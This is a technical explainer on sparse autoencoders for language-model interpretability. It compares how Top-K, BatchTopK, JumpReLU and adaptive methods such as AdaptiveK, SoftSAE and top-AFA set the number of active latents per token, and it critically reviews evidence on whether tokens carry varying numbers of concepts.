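If JumpReLU's thresholds in the example are 2.2 for the first three latents and 1.5 for the other three, tokens A, B and C have one, two and four active latents, and the error is 0.64. This is much lower than BatchTopK's 4.64 because JumpReLU uses seven active latents across the three tokens, while BatchTopK uses six. With a budget of seven, BatchTopK would make the same selection.

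### Training a threshold by gradient descent

A threshold, like a count, gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Moving $\theta_i$ slightly usually switches no latent on or off, so the objective stays the same until it jumps.

Averaged over all tokens, however, the objective does change smoothly, because there are always some tokens whose scores lie close to the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* derives the gradient of this average:

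$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[s_i \mid z_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the amount by which activating latent $i$ reduces the reconstruction error, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the latent's scores at the threshold. Gradient descent raises the threshold if activating the latent on borderline tokens reduces the error by less than $\lambda$ on average, and lowers it if the average reduction is more than $\lambda$.

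To estimate this gradient, training uses only the tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, uses the real step function to compute the autoencoder's output, but replaces the infinitely steep step with a finite slope across the window to compute gradients. If the window is too narrow, it contains few tokens and the estimate is noisy, while a window that is too wide biases the estimate by including tokens that aren't borderline. In the original method, the sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn from the reconstruction error alone.

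As with the L1 penalty, designers have to try several values of $\lambda$ to get the average L0 they want. *Jumping Ahead* also offers a penalty with an explicit target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2 .$$

Applying this formula to each token separately pulls every token's count towards the target, which brings back some of the uniformity of Top-K. Averaging the count over a batch before squaring would avoid that.

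### Anthropic's revision

JumpReLU's original training method was hard to use. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post connected with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong*, describes runs with the original method that needed about 2 billion tokens. For the first billion or more, L0 hardly fell, and raising the sparsity coefficient seemed to do nothing. The method also never worked in the author's toy models. Most people preferred BatchTopK, which was much easier to train.

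Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described how Anthropic had changed the procedure:

- The sparsity gradient reaches all the weights through the straight-through estimator, so the encoder and decoder can also adapt to the penalty.
- The penalty on a latent is $\lambda\tanh(4v)$, where $v$ is the latent's value multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. This rises from 0 and is already 0.96 at $v=0.5$, so for most active latents it is close to a plain count.
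- Training starts with about 10,000 active latents per token. The coefficient $\lambda$ begins at zero and increases steadily until the end of training. In *Jumping Ahead*, it reached its full value after 40 million of 8 billion tokens.
- A very small extra penalty applies to latents that are inactive, which greatly reduced the number of dead ones.

The window around the threshold is also tens of times wider relative to the size of the activations, which probably helps because more tokens contribute to each gradient estimate. But it's unclear which changes matter most, because Conerly and colleagues had not extensively tested the effect of every decision. They ask readers to treat the update like informal remarks at a lab meeting.

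According to the forum post, raising the coefficient in the revised method lowers L0, as a user would expect, in both toy and real models. Autoencoders trained with this method also did better than BatchTopK in sparse probing when the average L0 was high.

### The price of an active latent

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) put Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU into a common form using Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. The method adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, then adjusts $\lambda$ until the constraint holds. In slightly simplified form, the rules differ as follows.

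| Rule | Term added to the total reconstruction error | Value of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | $\sum_i \lambda_i(\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert_0-k)$ | Differs by token, so that each has $k$ active latents |
| BatchTopK | $\lambda\sum_i(\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert_0-k)$ | The same for the whole batch, so that the average is $k$ |
| JumpReLU | $\lambda\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert_0$ | Chosen in advance, with no constraint on the average |

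(One of their derivations for BatchTopK uses the absolute difference between a token's count and $k$. That would penalise a token for having fewer latents than average, which BatchTopK doesn't do.)

Activating one more latent adds the multiplier $\lambda$ to the objective, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than $\lambda$. In the three-token example, the directions are orthonormal, so keeping a score of $v$ reduces the error by $v^2$. We can therefore work out which values of $\lambda$ would lead to Top-K's choice of two latents per token.

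| Token | Lowest score kept | Highest score dropped | Price implied by Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 6.25 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.0 | 9 to 12.25 |

Top-K activates the same number of latents on every token, so the minimum error reduction a latent needs to be activated has to differ between tokens. It activates a latent on token A that reduces the error by 0.16 and rejects one on token C that would have reduced it by 9. BatchTopK applies the same minimum to every token in the batch, somewhere between 4 and 6.25 here, and lets the number of active latents vary. An L0 penalty also sets one minimum for all tokens, but the designer fixes it beforehand as $\lambda$. At $\lambda=3$, for example, token C's latent with a score of 2.0 would also be kept, because it reduces the error by 4.

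For a given average L0, the total error is lowest when adding one more latent would reduce the error by the same amount on every token. If it would reduce the error more on one token than on another, we can lower the total error by moving a latent from the second token to the first, without changing the average L0. This is the main argument for an adaptive budget. It concerns reconstruction and requires no assumption about how many concepts a token contains.

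The signal-processing literature has the same result for a single score. As *AbsTopK* notes, JumpReLU is a form of hard thresholding, which exactly minimizes squared error plus a fixed penalty for each non-zero entry.

With overlapping directions, the price account is only approximate for BatchTopK. It compares scores, and a high score may be partly interference, in which case activating the latent reduces the error by less than the score suggests. JumpReLU can correct for this. Its thresholds settle where a borderline latent reduces the error by $\lambda$ on average, and at a score of $\theta_i$ the reduction is

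$$s_i=2\theta_i r-\theta_i^2,$$

where $r$ is the amount of the latent's direction that the other active latents have left unexplained. If the score is accurate, $r$ equals $\theta_i$ and the threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If part of the score is interference, $r$ is smaller and the threshold has to be higher. The thresholds of 1.5 and 2.2 in the example could both correspond to a price of 2.25, provided that about 27% of a borderline score on the first three latents was interference. In the example itself there is no interference, and a single threshold of 1.8 would do just as well.

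### The comparisons of 2024

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with average budgets of 16, 32 and 64. They measured reconstruction error and how much worse the language model predicted the next token when they replaced its activation with the reconstruction. BatchTopK did better than Top-K on both measures in both models. This is a fairly clean test of letting the count vary, since the two methods differ in little else.

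BatchTopK's results against JumpReLU were mixed. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and did less damage to the language model's predictions at every budget. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower reconstruction error at every budget but did less damage to predictions only at a budget of 16, so more accurate reconstruction doesn't always preserve the model's predictions better.

The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to JumpReLU. Bussmann and colleagues trained all their autoencoders on a billion tokens, while *Jumping Ahead* used 8 billion. If the forum post is right about the original method, a billion tokens may be too few for L0 to settle. Bussmann and colleagues also did not assess whether people could interpret the latents.

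*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU with Top-K at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. At the same average L0, JumpReLU preserved the language model's predictions at least as well as Top-K, and often slightly better. Five people rated 405 latents and found those from JumpReLU, Top-K and gated autoencoders similarly interpretable. The paper calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement". Together, the 2024 results suggest that letting the count vary modestly improves reconstruction.

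### What the spread of counts measures

Bussmann and colleagues also plotted how many latents were active on each token in a BatchTopK autoencoder. Some tokens had only one, and others had more than 80. A peak at the low end came from the start-of-text token, a marker that precedes the first word of a sequence. They argue that this token's activation contains little information, so BatchTopK can use its latents on other tokens.

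The saving on this marker is small, though. The sequences were up to 128 tokens long. At $k=32$, using one latent instead of 32 on the marker frees 31 latents, or about a quarter of a latent for each of the other 127 tokens. If the variable count explains BatchTopK's advantage, most of the benefit must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

As with "Canada", the number of active latents on a token depends on the dictionary, so the plot doesn't show that some tokens contain one concept and others 80. The start-of-text token is a good example. Nothing comes before it, so its activation is always the same, and a dictionary can represent it with one dedicated latent, however many concepts it contains. Ayonrinde, using nearly the same rule on GPT-2 small, found about 10 active latents on this token and remarked that an ideal autoencoder would need only one.

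The count also depends on the length of the activation. If we halve all of token C's scores, the highest is 2.0, so none passes a threshold of 2.5. Top-K would still keep the same two latents, but the adaptive count falls from three to zero even though the mixture of directions hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by scaling every activation to the same length before training, as Ayonrinde does.

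Stępień and colleagues also object that the variation under a global threshold is "largely incidental", because several high scores on one token may reflect redundancy or noise rather than several distinct concepts. For instance, two latents that have learned slightly different versions of the same concept could both pass the threshold and count as two concepts.

### What the two methods still assume

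In both methods, the designer chooses the average number of active latents per token, directly through $k$ in BatchTopK and through $\lambda$ or a target in JumpReLU. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trains both kinds at 80 and at 160 active latents, and neither method provides a way to tell which number is right. The average can also change after training, because the threshold depends on the training text. On very different text, such as computer code, the autoencoder may use more or fewer than $k$ latents per token on average.

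Lubana and colleagues show that the penalties in all these methods treat every position in a text alike, which amounts to assuming that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at the first word as at the thousandth. This assumption is fairly weak for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, because a uniform penalty doesn't stop later tokens from having more active latents if more of their scores are high.

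The assumption that large activations are the important ones is harder to avoid. Ayonrinde defends it by pointing out that decoder directions have length one, so a latent with a small value can move the reconstruction only slightly and has little effect on the error. JumpReLU relies on the assumption less than BatchTopK does, because it compares each latent with its own threshold and latents may operate at different scales, but it still discards each latent's lowest scores. Ayonrinde concedes that a weak activation could be critical in a particular context. This is compatible with the argument about distance, since a small change to the reconstruction might still have a large effect on what the language model does next.

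Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but very large values crowd out weaker but more informative ones. Their alternative first ranks latents by their activity across the batch, for example by the L2 norm of their scores, and then selects activations only from the highest-ranked latents. On Pythia-160M, a small research model, this improved sparse probing and reduced feature absorption, but BatchTopK still had the lowest reconstruction error. We'd expect this pattern if the largest activations are not always the most important.

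The evidence for the lottery itself is weaker. Oozeer and colleagues say that their L2 ranking places a latent with a value of 10 on half of all tokens above one with a value of 100 on 5% of them. But over 100 tokens the norms are about 71 and 224, so the rare, large latent ranks higher. They also designed a test to show directly which latents BatchTopK neglects, using synthetic data with known frequencies and strengths. Their own method trained poorly on that data, and they had not completed the test when they published.

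## Can the budget be set separately for each token?

A shared threshold can count near-duplicate latents as separate concepts, so Stępień and colleagues consider the variation it produces between tokens incidental. They instead predict a budget from each activation and keep that many of the highest-scoring latents.

A predicted budget doesn't remove redundancy either. Suppose a token's three highest scores are 4.0, 3.9 and 3.0, and the first two belong to near-duplicates. With a budget of two, the token would keep both and lose the latent that adds something new. The prediction controls how many latents are active, but the ranking still controls which ones. (Matching pursuit, which subtracts each chosen latent's contribution before choosing the next, deals with duplicates more directly.)

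A method that predicts the budget also needs some measure of how much an activation contains. AdaptiveK uses another language model's rating of the text, SoftSAE uses the reconstruction error, and Approximate Feature Activation uses the length of the activation.

### AdaptiveK: a rating of the text

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rate 250,000 passages of 1,024 tokens for complexity, from 0 to 10. They then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict each rating from the activation of the passage's last token. A sigmoid curve converts the predicted rating $c$ into a budget. With their default settings, it is

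$$k=20+\frac{300}{1+e^{-6(c/10-0.5)}}.$$

A predicted rating of 3.2 gives a budget of 95 latents, and one of 9.2 gives a budget of 298.

The ratings measure how hard a passage is to read more than how many concepts it contains. The prompt weights six qualities:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lexical complexity | 20% |
| Syntactic complexity | 20% |
| Conceptual density | 25% |
| Domain specificity | 15% |
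| Logical structure | 10% |
| Dependence on outside context | 10% |

The number of distinct concepts is one of five criteria under conceptual density. Long sentences and frequent passive voice also raise the rating. Even the concept count covers ideas GPT-4.1-mini finds in the whole passage, while the budget applies to a single activation. If the passage ends in a comma, the comma gets a budget based on everything before it.

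AdaptiveK can also assign budgets at other positions, but they vary little. On Gemma 2 9B, the budget was 267 at the tenth token, 285 at the 200th and 290 at the 1,000th. Budgets could still differ more between neighbouring tokens, but the probe was trained on ratings of whole passages, which did little to encourage such differences.

The probe is moderately accurate. On Pythia-70M, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72, with a typical error of 1.4 points. Near the middle of the scale, the budget changes by about 45 latents per point, so a typical error shifts the budget by about 60 latents. In one of the paper's examples, the probe predicted 3.2 for a passage rated 1.2, so the passage got 95 latents, about twice as many as its true rating would have given it.

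Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower reconstruction error than seven other kinds of autoencoder at the same sparsity. But all of these autoencoders trained on only 250,000 activations, one per passage, or about 122 training steps at their batch size. Bussmann and colleagues used a billion tokens. AdaptiveK also adds a small L1 penalty, so a variable budget isn't its only difference from plain Top-K.

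Their test of the sigmoid's steepness on Gemma 2 2B gives better evidence about the variable budget. A steeper sigmoid spreads the tokens' budgets further apart.

| Steepness | Range of budgets | Average budget | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Between the first row and the last, the range of budgets triples and the average budget rises by 44 latents, yet explained variance rises by only 0.004. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. The small gain also suggests that matching the budget to the rating improves reconstruction very little, and that AdaptiveK's advantage over Top-K comes mostly from something else.

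AdaptiveK required 250,000 ratings, which limited the size of the training set. Yao and colleagues present it as a way to avoid training several autoencoders at different budgets, and a single run took about 11,100 minutes, compared with 13,800 to 14,000 for the alternatives. The designer still sets the general level of the budget by choosing its range. Raising the upper limit from 320 to 640 raised the average budget from 214 to 415 and explained variance from 0.743 to 0.789.

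### SoftSAE: a budget learned from reconstruction error

SoftSAE, the method of Stępień and colleagues, needs no ratings. A small neural network reads the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and predicts a budget

$$\hat{k}=2k\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})\big),$$

where $k$ is the average that the designer wants. The prediction equals $k$ when the network's output is zero, and no token can get more than $2k$.

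Training this network is difficult for the same reason as training a threshold: changing $\hat{k}$ from 3.1 to 3.2 doesn't change which latents Top-K selects. SoftSAE therefore trains with a soft Top-K, introduced by Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, which gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast LapSum*, write the weight of a latent with score $z_i$ as

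$$p_i=F\!\left(\frac{z_i-b}{t}\right),\qquad \sum_i p_i=\hat{k}.$$

$F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, which is an S-shaped curve. The temperature $t$ controls how gradual the cutoff is, and the threshold $b$ is the value that makes the weights add up to $\hat{k}$.

Token C from the earlier example has scores of 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.0, 0.3 and 0. With $\hat{k}=3$ and $t=0.5$, the weights are 0.98, 0.94, 0.85, 0.22, 0.01 and 0.00. If $\hat{k}$ rises slightly, about 80% of the extra weight goes to the third and fourth latents, which are closest to the cutoff. The reconstruction error then changes smoothly, and a decrease shows that a larger budget would help this token.

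A larger budget usually does help, so training needs a counterweight. SoftSAE adds the penalty

$$S=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta(\bar{k}-k)}\right),$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average of the predicted budgets. With $\beta=5$, the penalty is 0.001 when the average is one latent below the target, 0.14 at the target and 1.0 when it is one above. Individual tokens can depart from the target at no cost, provided that others compensate.

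SoftSAE therefore treats an input as complex if additional latents reduce its reconstruction error by a relatively large amount. This is close to the principle behind BatchTopK, because a penalty on the average number of latents rises by the same amount whichever token gets another latent. SoftSAE could improve on BatchTopK by using the actual change in error instead of the raw scores, which overlapping latents inflate. There is no room for this improvement when directions don't overlap, as in the three-token example, where no other allocation of six latents has a lower total error than BatchTopK's.

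Soft weights also let the autoencoder give a latent a tiny weight and a very large value, so that it contributes to the reconstruction while using hardly any of the budget. Stępień and colleagues close this loophole by freezing the predictor and switching to ordinary Top-K for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps on Gemma 2 2B. After training, SoftSAE rounds $\hat{k}$ and applies ordinary Top-K.

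They illustrate the predictor with image embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Pictures of a single object on a plain background, many of them birds, got the smallest budgets, and pictures with text or several objects got the largest. When they covered parts of complicated pictures with black rectangles, the budget fell, but it fell further when they blurred those parts or filled them in to match the background. They suspect that the predictor partly responds to the rectangles' sharp edges as if they were information. This is consistent with the training objective, since an artificial edge may well take extra latents to reconstruct even if it is meaningless.

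SoftSAE took about 6 hours to train on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 2.5 for the other methods, and about 2 hours on CLIP, compared with 1.5. Stępień and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to the soft Top-K, which becomes a bottleneck in large dictionaries. The predictor also adds computation because its hidden layer is as wide as the dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, this means about 38 million extra weights, as many as in the encoder.

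Computing the threshold $b$ may become faster. Earlier software found it by repeated guessing, adding up all the weights at each step. Antczak and colleagues replace this with one sort and one pass through the scores. On a batch of 16 lists of 4,096 scores, that change made the calculation about 12 times faster, and further optimisation for graphics processors made it about 73 times faster overall. They tested the faster version on 3D rendering and on images altered to fool a classifier, but not on sparse autoencoders.

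### Approximate Feature Activation: matching a length

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) sets each token's budget from the length of its activation. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular directions of length one, each scaled by a strength, then by Pythagoras' theorem its squared length equals the sum of the squared strengths. The paper's rule, top-AFA, therefore keeps the top-ranked latents up to the point where the length of the vector of their values is closest to the length of the activation. An additional training penalty, $(\|\mathbf{a}\|_2-\|\mathbf{x}\|_2)^2$, pushes the two lengths closer together.

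The directions in a real dictionary overlap, so the two lengths agree only approximately. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}{1+\varepsilon(h-1)}\;\le\;\|\mathbf{a}\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}{1-\varepsilon(h-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of latents and $\varepsilon$ is the largest overlap between any two directions. With the 12,288 latents they use for GPT-2 small, the upper bound is meaningful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00008. Trained dictionaries are nowhere near this. Lee and colleagues found that the largest overlap often exceeds a theoretical limit which, for this dictionary, works out at about 0.5. The approximation may still hold reasonably well in practice, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

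Matching the full length also works against sparsity. In the three-token example, the directions are perpendicular, so the approximation is exact. The lengths match only when every positive score is included, so tokens A, B and C get four, four and five latents. Token A has only one large score, 7.0, but top-AFA also keeps the scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 because they contribute to the token's length.

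The same thing happens on a larger scale in GPT-2 small. These are some of the results for layer 6, where the weight is the strength of the length-matching penalty:

| Method | Average L0 | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K, $k=32$ | 32 | 0.065 |
| Top-K, $k=256$ | 256 | 0.026 |
| BatchTopK, $k=1{,}024$ | 1,024 | 0.000165 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| Top-AFA, weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
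| Top-AFA, weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.000164 |

Lee and colleagues recommend a weight of 1/32 and conclude that top-AFA matches or outperforms Top-K and BatchTopK without having to choose $k$. But at that weight, top-AFA uses over 2,000 active latents to reconstruct 768 numbers, and BatchTopK has nearly the same error with half as many. With so many active latents, low error isn't evidence that the dictionary is good. At the one setting where top-AFA uses a few hundred active latents, its error is twice that of Top-K with 32 active latents.

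The method also requires tuning. Changing the penalty weight from 1/32 to 1/128 reduced the average L0 from 2,037 to 315 at layer 6, but only from 2,104 to 1,579 at layer 8. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that top-AFA improves on the alternatives only with the extra penalty, and that they don't know why other weights work less well. The method needs no ratings or predictor, so its main drawback is the loss of sparsity.

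### Restricting which latents can compete

Sampled-SAE, a method from Oozeer and colleagues, restricts BatchTopK to a pool of the $K\ell$ latents most active across the batch, where $K$ is the average budget and the designer chooses $\ell$. It does not measure a token's complexity.

At $\ell=1$ the pool has only $K$ latents, so each token uses every latent in the pool that has a positive score on that token. As $\ell$ grows, tokens can differ more in which latents they use, until the pool includes the whole dictionary and the method becomes BatchTopK. The improvement in sparse probing occurred with small pools, at $\ell$ from 3 to 5.

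### How much does a variable budget improve reconstruction?

Stępień and colleagues compared SoftSAE with Top-K and BatchTopK on CLIP embeddings and on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the explained variance for some of their budgets, with the average L0 in brackets for the two adaptive methods. For Top-K, the average L0 equals the target.

| Activations | Target | Top-K | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
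|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 0.863 | 0.867 (61.9) | 0.865 (62.6) |
| CLIP | 100 | 0.904 | 0.912 (108.3) | 0.906 (104.2) |
| CLIP | 180 | 0.955 | 0.963 (195.7) | 0.954 (187.2) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40 | 0.857 | 0.857 (38.3) | 0.846 (36.7) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 (75.6) | 0.874 (74.4) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 160 | 0.904 | 0.904 (150.6) | 0.891 (152.7) |

BatchTopK missed its budget on both CLIP and Gemma, and it seems to have a clear advantage only on CLIP. There it used 108 latents for a target of 100, probably because Stępień and colleagues trained on one collection of images and tested on another, which changes how many scores pass a fixed threshold. Interpolating between the Top-K results suggests that Top-K with 108 latents would explain about 0.910 of the variance, so the extra latents account for roughly 0.006 of BatchTopK's lead of 0.008.

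On Gemma, BatchTopK used fewer latents than its target, so the ties understate its performance. After the same adjustment, its advantage is 0.002 to 0.003 on both kinds of activations, at every budget where the comparison is possible. The difference is small but consistent, though the published figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. BatchTopK also did better in Lee and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small. At budgets of 32, 64 and 128, with the average L0 almost exactly matched, its reconstruction error was 2% to 6% lower than Top-K's at all three layers they tested.

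SoftSAE shows no such advantage. The paper's text describes it as slightly better than BatchTopK on CLIP, but BatchTopK is ahead at every budget in the detailed results. Adjusted for the number of active latents, SoftSAE is slightly below even Top-K on CLIP, and 0.005 to 0.012 below it on Gemma at budgets of 40 and above. Stępień and colleagues consider the loss worthwhile because other measures improve, including feature absorption at most budgets. For reconstructing activations, though, a learned budget takes more compute to train than a shared threshold and works less well.

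A variable budget probably gains little because it only reallocates the least useful latents. On Gemma 2 2B, doubling the Top-K budget from 40 to 80 raises explained variance by 0.025, or about 0.0006 per added latent. Moving a latent from one token to another gains only the difference between two amounts of about that size. The example of token C, where Top-K discarded a score of 3.0, makes the benefit look much larger than it is in these experiments.

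Tokens could therefore contain widely different numbers of concepts even if varying the budget improves reconstruction only slightly. A fixed budget would lose little accuracy if the concepts it missed were all faint.

A larger budget can also make latents less reliable, even as it lowers reconstruction error. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that raising $k$ from 32 to 128 in Top-K autoencoders on GPT-2 reduced the error, but the chance that a rare latent (one active on 0.5% to 5% of activations) stayed active under paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. With a larger $k$, more latents have scores close to the cutoff, where they are most likely to drop out. The experiment varied $k$ between autoencoders, not between tokens. But AdaptiveK and SoftSAE rank latents in the same way, so rare latents may also be least reliable on the inputs that get the largest budgets.

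## Do tokens carry different numbers of concepts?

The small gain in reconstruction from a variable budget doesn't establish whether tokens carry different numbers of concepts. Some researchers look for such differences in the language model's activations. This avoids any assumption about the dictionary, but the measures describe many activations together, never a single token. Others use an autoencoder, which gives a number for each token but counts latents rather than concepts.

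### Dimension grows along a text

Lubana and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, on texts from a large public collection called the Pile. They wanted to know the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. The usual estimators were too slow or stopped rising too early, so they defined their own. It takes the activations at position $t$ in $M$ different texts, scales each to length one, and computes

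$$\hat d(t)=\left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\mathbf{x}_{t,i}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{t,j}\big)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

Each inner product is the cosine similarity between the activations of two texts, so the estimate, called an effective rank, is one divided by the average squared cosine. If the activations spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/50 and the estimate is 50. If nearly all the activations point the same way, the estimate is close to 1.

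In both models, the estimate rises steadily with position. When Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text, the estimate stayed almost flat. This was expected, because shuffling turns every position into a random sample of all positions, so the comparison only confirms that the estimator doesn't drift by itself. Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations become denser along a text, and that the number of concepts needed to explain them therefore varies with context.

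That last step is doubtful, because an effective rank describes a set of activations and says little about how many concepts each one contains. Suppose a model has 100 concepts with perpendicular directions, all equally common and equally strong when present:

| Contents of each text's activation | Concepts per token | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten concepts every time | 10 | 1 |
| One concept, chosen at random from the 100 | 1 | 100 |
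| Ten concepts, chosen at random from the 100 | 10 | 55 |

Increasing the number of random concepts per token from one to ten lowers the effective rank from 100 to 55, because activations with ten concepts overlap more. The estimator measures how much the texts differ at a given position. We'd expect that to grow with position anyway, because the number of tokens an activation depends on rises from one at the first position to 500 at the 500th.

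The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation. If a component common to all texts makes up half of each activation's squared length, the effective rank can't exceed 4, however varied the other half is. If the common component shrinks to 40%, the limit rises to 6.25. So the estimate could rise just because the common component makes up less of later activations.

Later tokens may still carry more concepts. Gao and colleagues suspected that they do, because their autoencoders reconstructed later tokens less well. But the rise in dimension adds little evidence for this.

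### Entropy rises and then levels off

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured information more directly. Each latent in their autoencoder is either 0 or 1, and training penalises the entropy of these values over a batch. The entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify one activation from the set. They checked the method on synthetic vectors, each the sum of a random selection from $r$ perpendicular directions. Such vectors should have an entropy of $r$ bits, and the estimates matched this.

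They then ran 262,144 texts through Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, and trained a separate binary autoencoder for each layer at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens, then levelled off. In deeper layers it was higher and levelled off later. Cho and colleagues suggest that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, and that once it is used up, the model drops or distorts older information. If they are right, a position-dependent budget would need to grow only early in a text.

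However, entropy is also a property of a set of vectors. In the synthetic test, a set with $r=100$ has an entropy of 100 bits, while the average vector in it contains 50 directions.

Another of their experiments shows that longer contexts don't always raise entropy. They gave the model film reviews labelled by sentiment, followed by a new review to classify, and measured the activations at the final token. Entropy fell as the number of labelled examples increased, even though the prompts got longer. Cho and colleagues infer that the examples help the model remove information it doesn't need for the task. The examples may also make the final activations more alike across prompts, which would lower the entropy of the set regardless of how many concepts each one contained.

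### How much of the growth is memory?

Later activations could be richer because the model carries information forward from earlier tokens. To test this, Lubana and colleagues projected the activation at one position onto the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 preceding tokens, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance.

This overstates how informative the context is. The projection uses the current activation to find the combination of the 500 earlier activations that best matches it. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly, and adding more earlier activations can never reduce the share captured. As a stricter test, Lubana and colleagues trained an attention module to reconstruct Gemma 2 2B's activations from earlier ones. The module alone explained 29% of the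 variance on simple stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text. The part of an activation that can be predicted from earlier ones is therefore substantial, but probably well below 80%.

There is evidence that the current token matters too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared the model's activations at the end of 38,000 prompts with its activations for single tokens on their own. The similarity was very high at every layer, and the prompt's last token was often close to the best match.

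Remembered information still counts as a concept if the model represents it at the current token. If a text is about casinos, the model may represent that topic at every word. But a budget that grew along the text would use latents to encode the same topic again at each position. Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that attention can assemble from the context and a novel remainder. Only the remainder has a sparsity budget. On web text, its normalised reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as BatchTopK's and slightly below Top-K's 0.144. The comparison somewhat favours Temporal Feature Analysis, because the part built from context can use any number of latents.

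Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this method still assumes the amount of novelty follows the same distribution at every position. That seems more plausible than making the same assumption about the whole activation, but a token that opens a new topic presumably brings more novelty than the second half of a familiar name.

### A network whose variables are known

With artificial data, researchers can see how many things a network represents at each position. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a small transformer on "sentences" of 32 tokens generated by a binary tree. The root symbol produces two symbols, each of which produces two more, and so on for five levels. Every hidden symbol is a variable that summarises the tokens below it. Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted each activation as a sum of directions for the tree's 63 symbols to see which ones the network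 had encoded.

They expected the network to replace details with summaries as soon as it could. By the third layer, position 7 should encode three variables: its own token, the parent of tokens 5 and 6, and the grandparent of tokens 1 to 4. Position 8 completes a group of eight, so it should need only one variable summarising the whole group. The measured encodings followed this scheme in the first two layers, but less neatly in the third, where some variables lasted longer than expected and others appeared early.

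This is the clearest case of tokens carrying different numbers of concepts, because it doesn't depend on an autoencoder or on a measure of variety across texts. The number depends on the token's place in the sentence's structure. It can drop from one token to the next, so a budget that always increased with position would fit badly. In natural language, the end of a phrase might similarly need fewer concepts than the word before it, although natural language has no such tidy tree and a large model may keep details that this network could safely discard.

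### The same distribution at every position

If the number of concepts does vary with context, how badly do standard autoencoders handle it? Lubana and colleagues answer by reading the training objective as a statement of probability. The best latents minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty, and minimising a sum is the same as maximising the exponential of its negative. The penalty term then acts as a prior, which is an assumption about the latents before anyone has seen the activation. For an L0 penalty, it is

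$$P(\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_T)\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda\|\mathbf{a}_t\|_0}.$$

The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product of identical factors, one per token. This implies that the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position (time-invariant sparsity), and that the latents on one token give no information about those on the next. Top-K fixes the number at $k$, while BatchTopK lets it vary around a mean of $k$ that is the same at every position.

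Lubana and colleagues conclude that standard autoencoders assume sparsity stays roughly constant along a text. This is right for Top-K but too strong for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which can activate more latents on later tokens.

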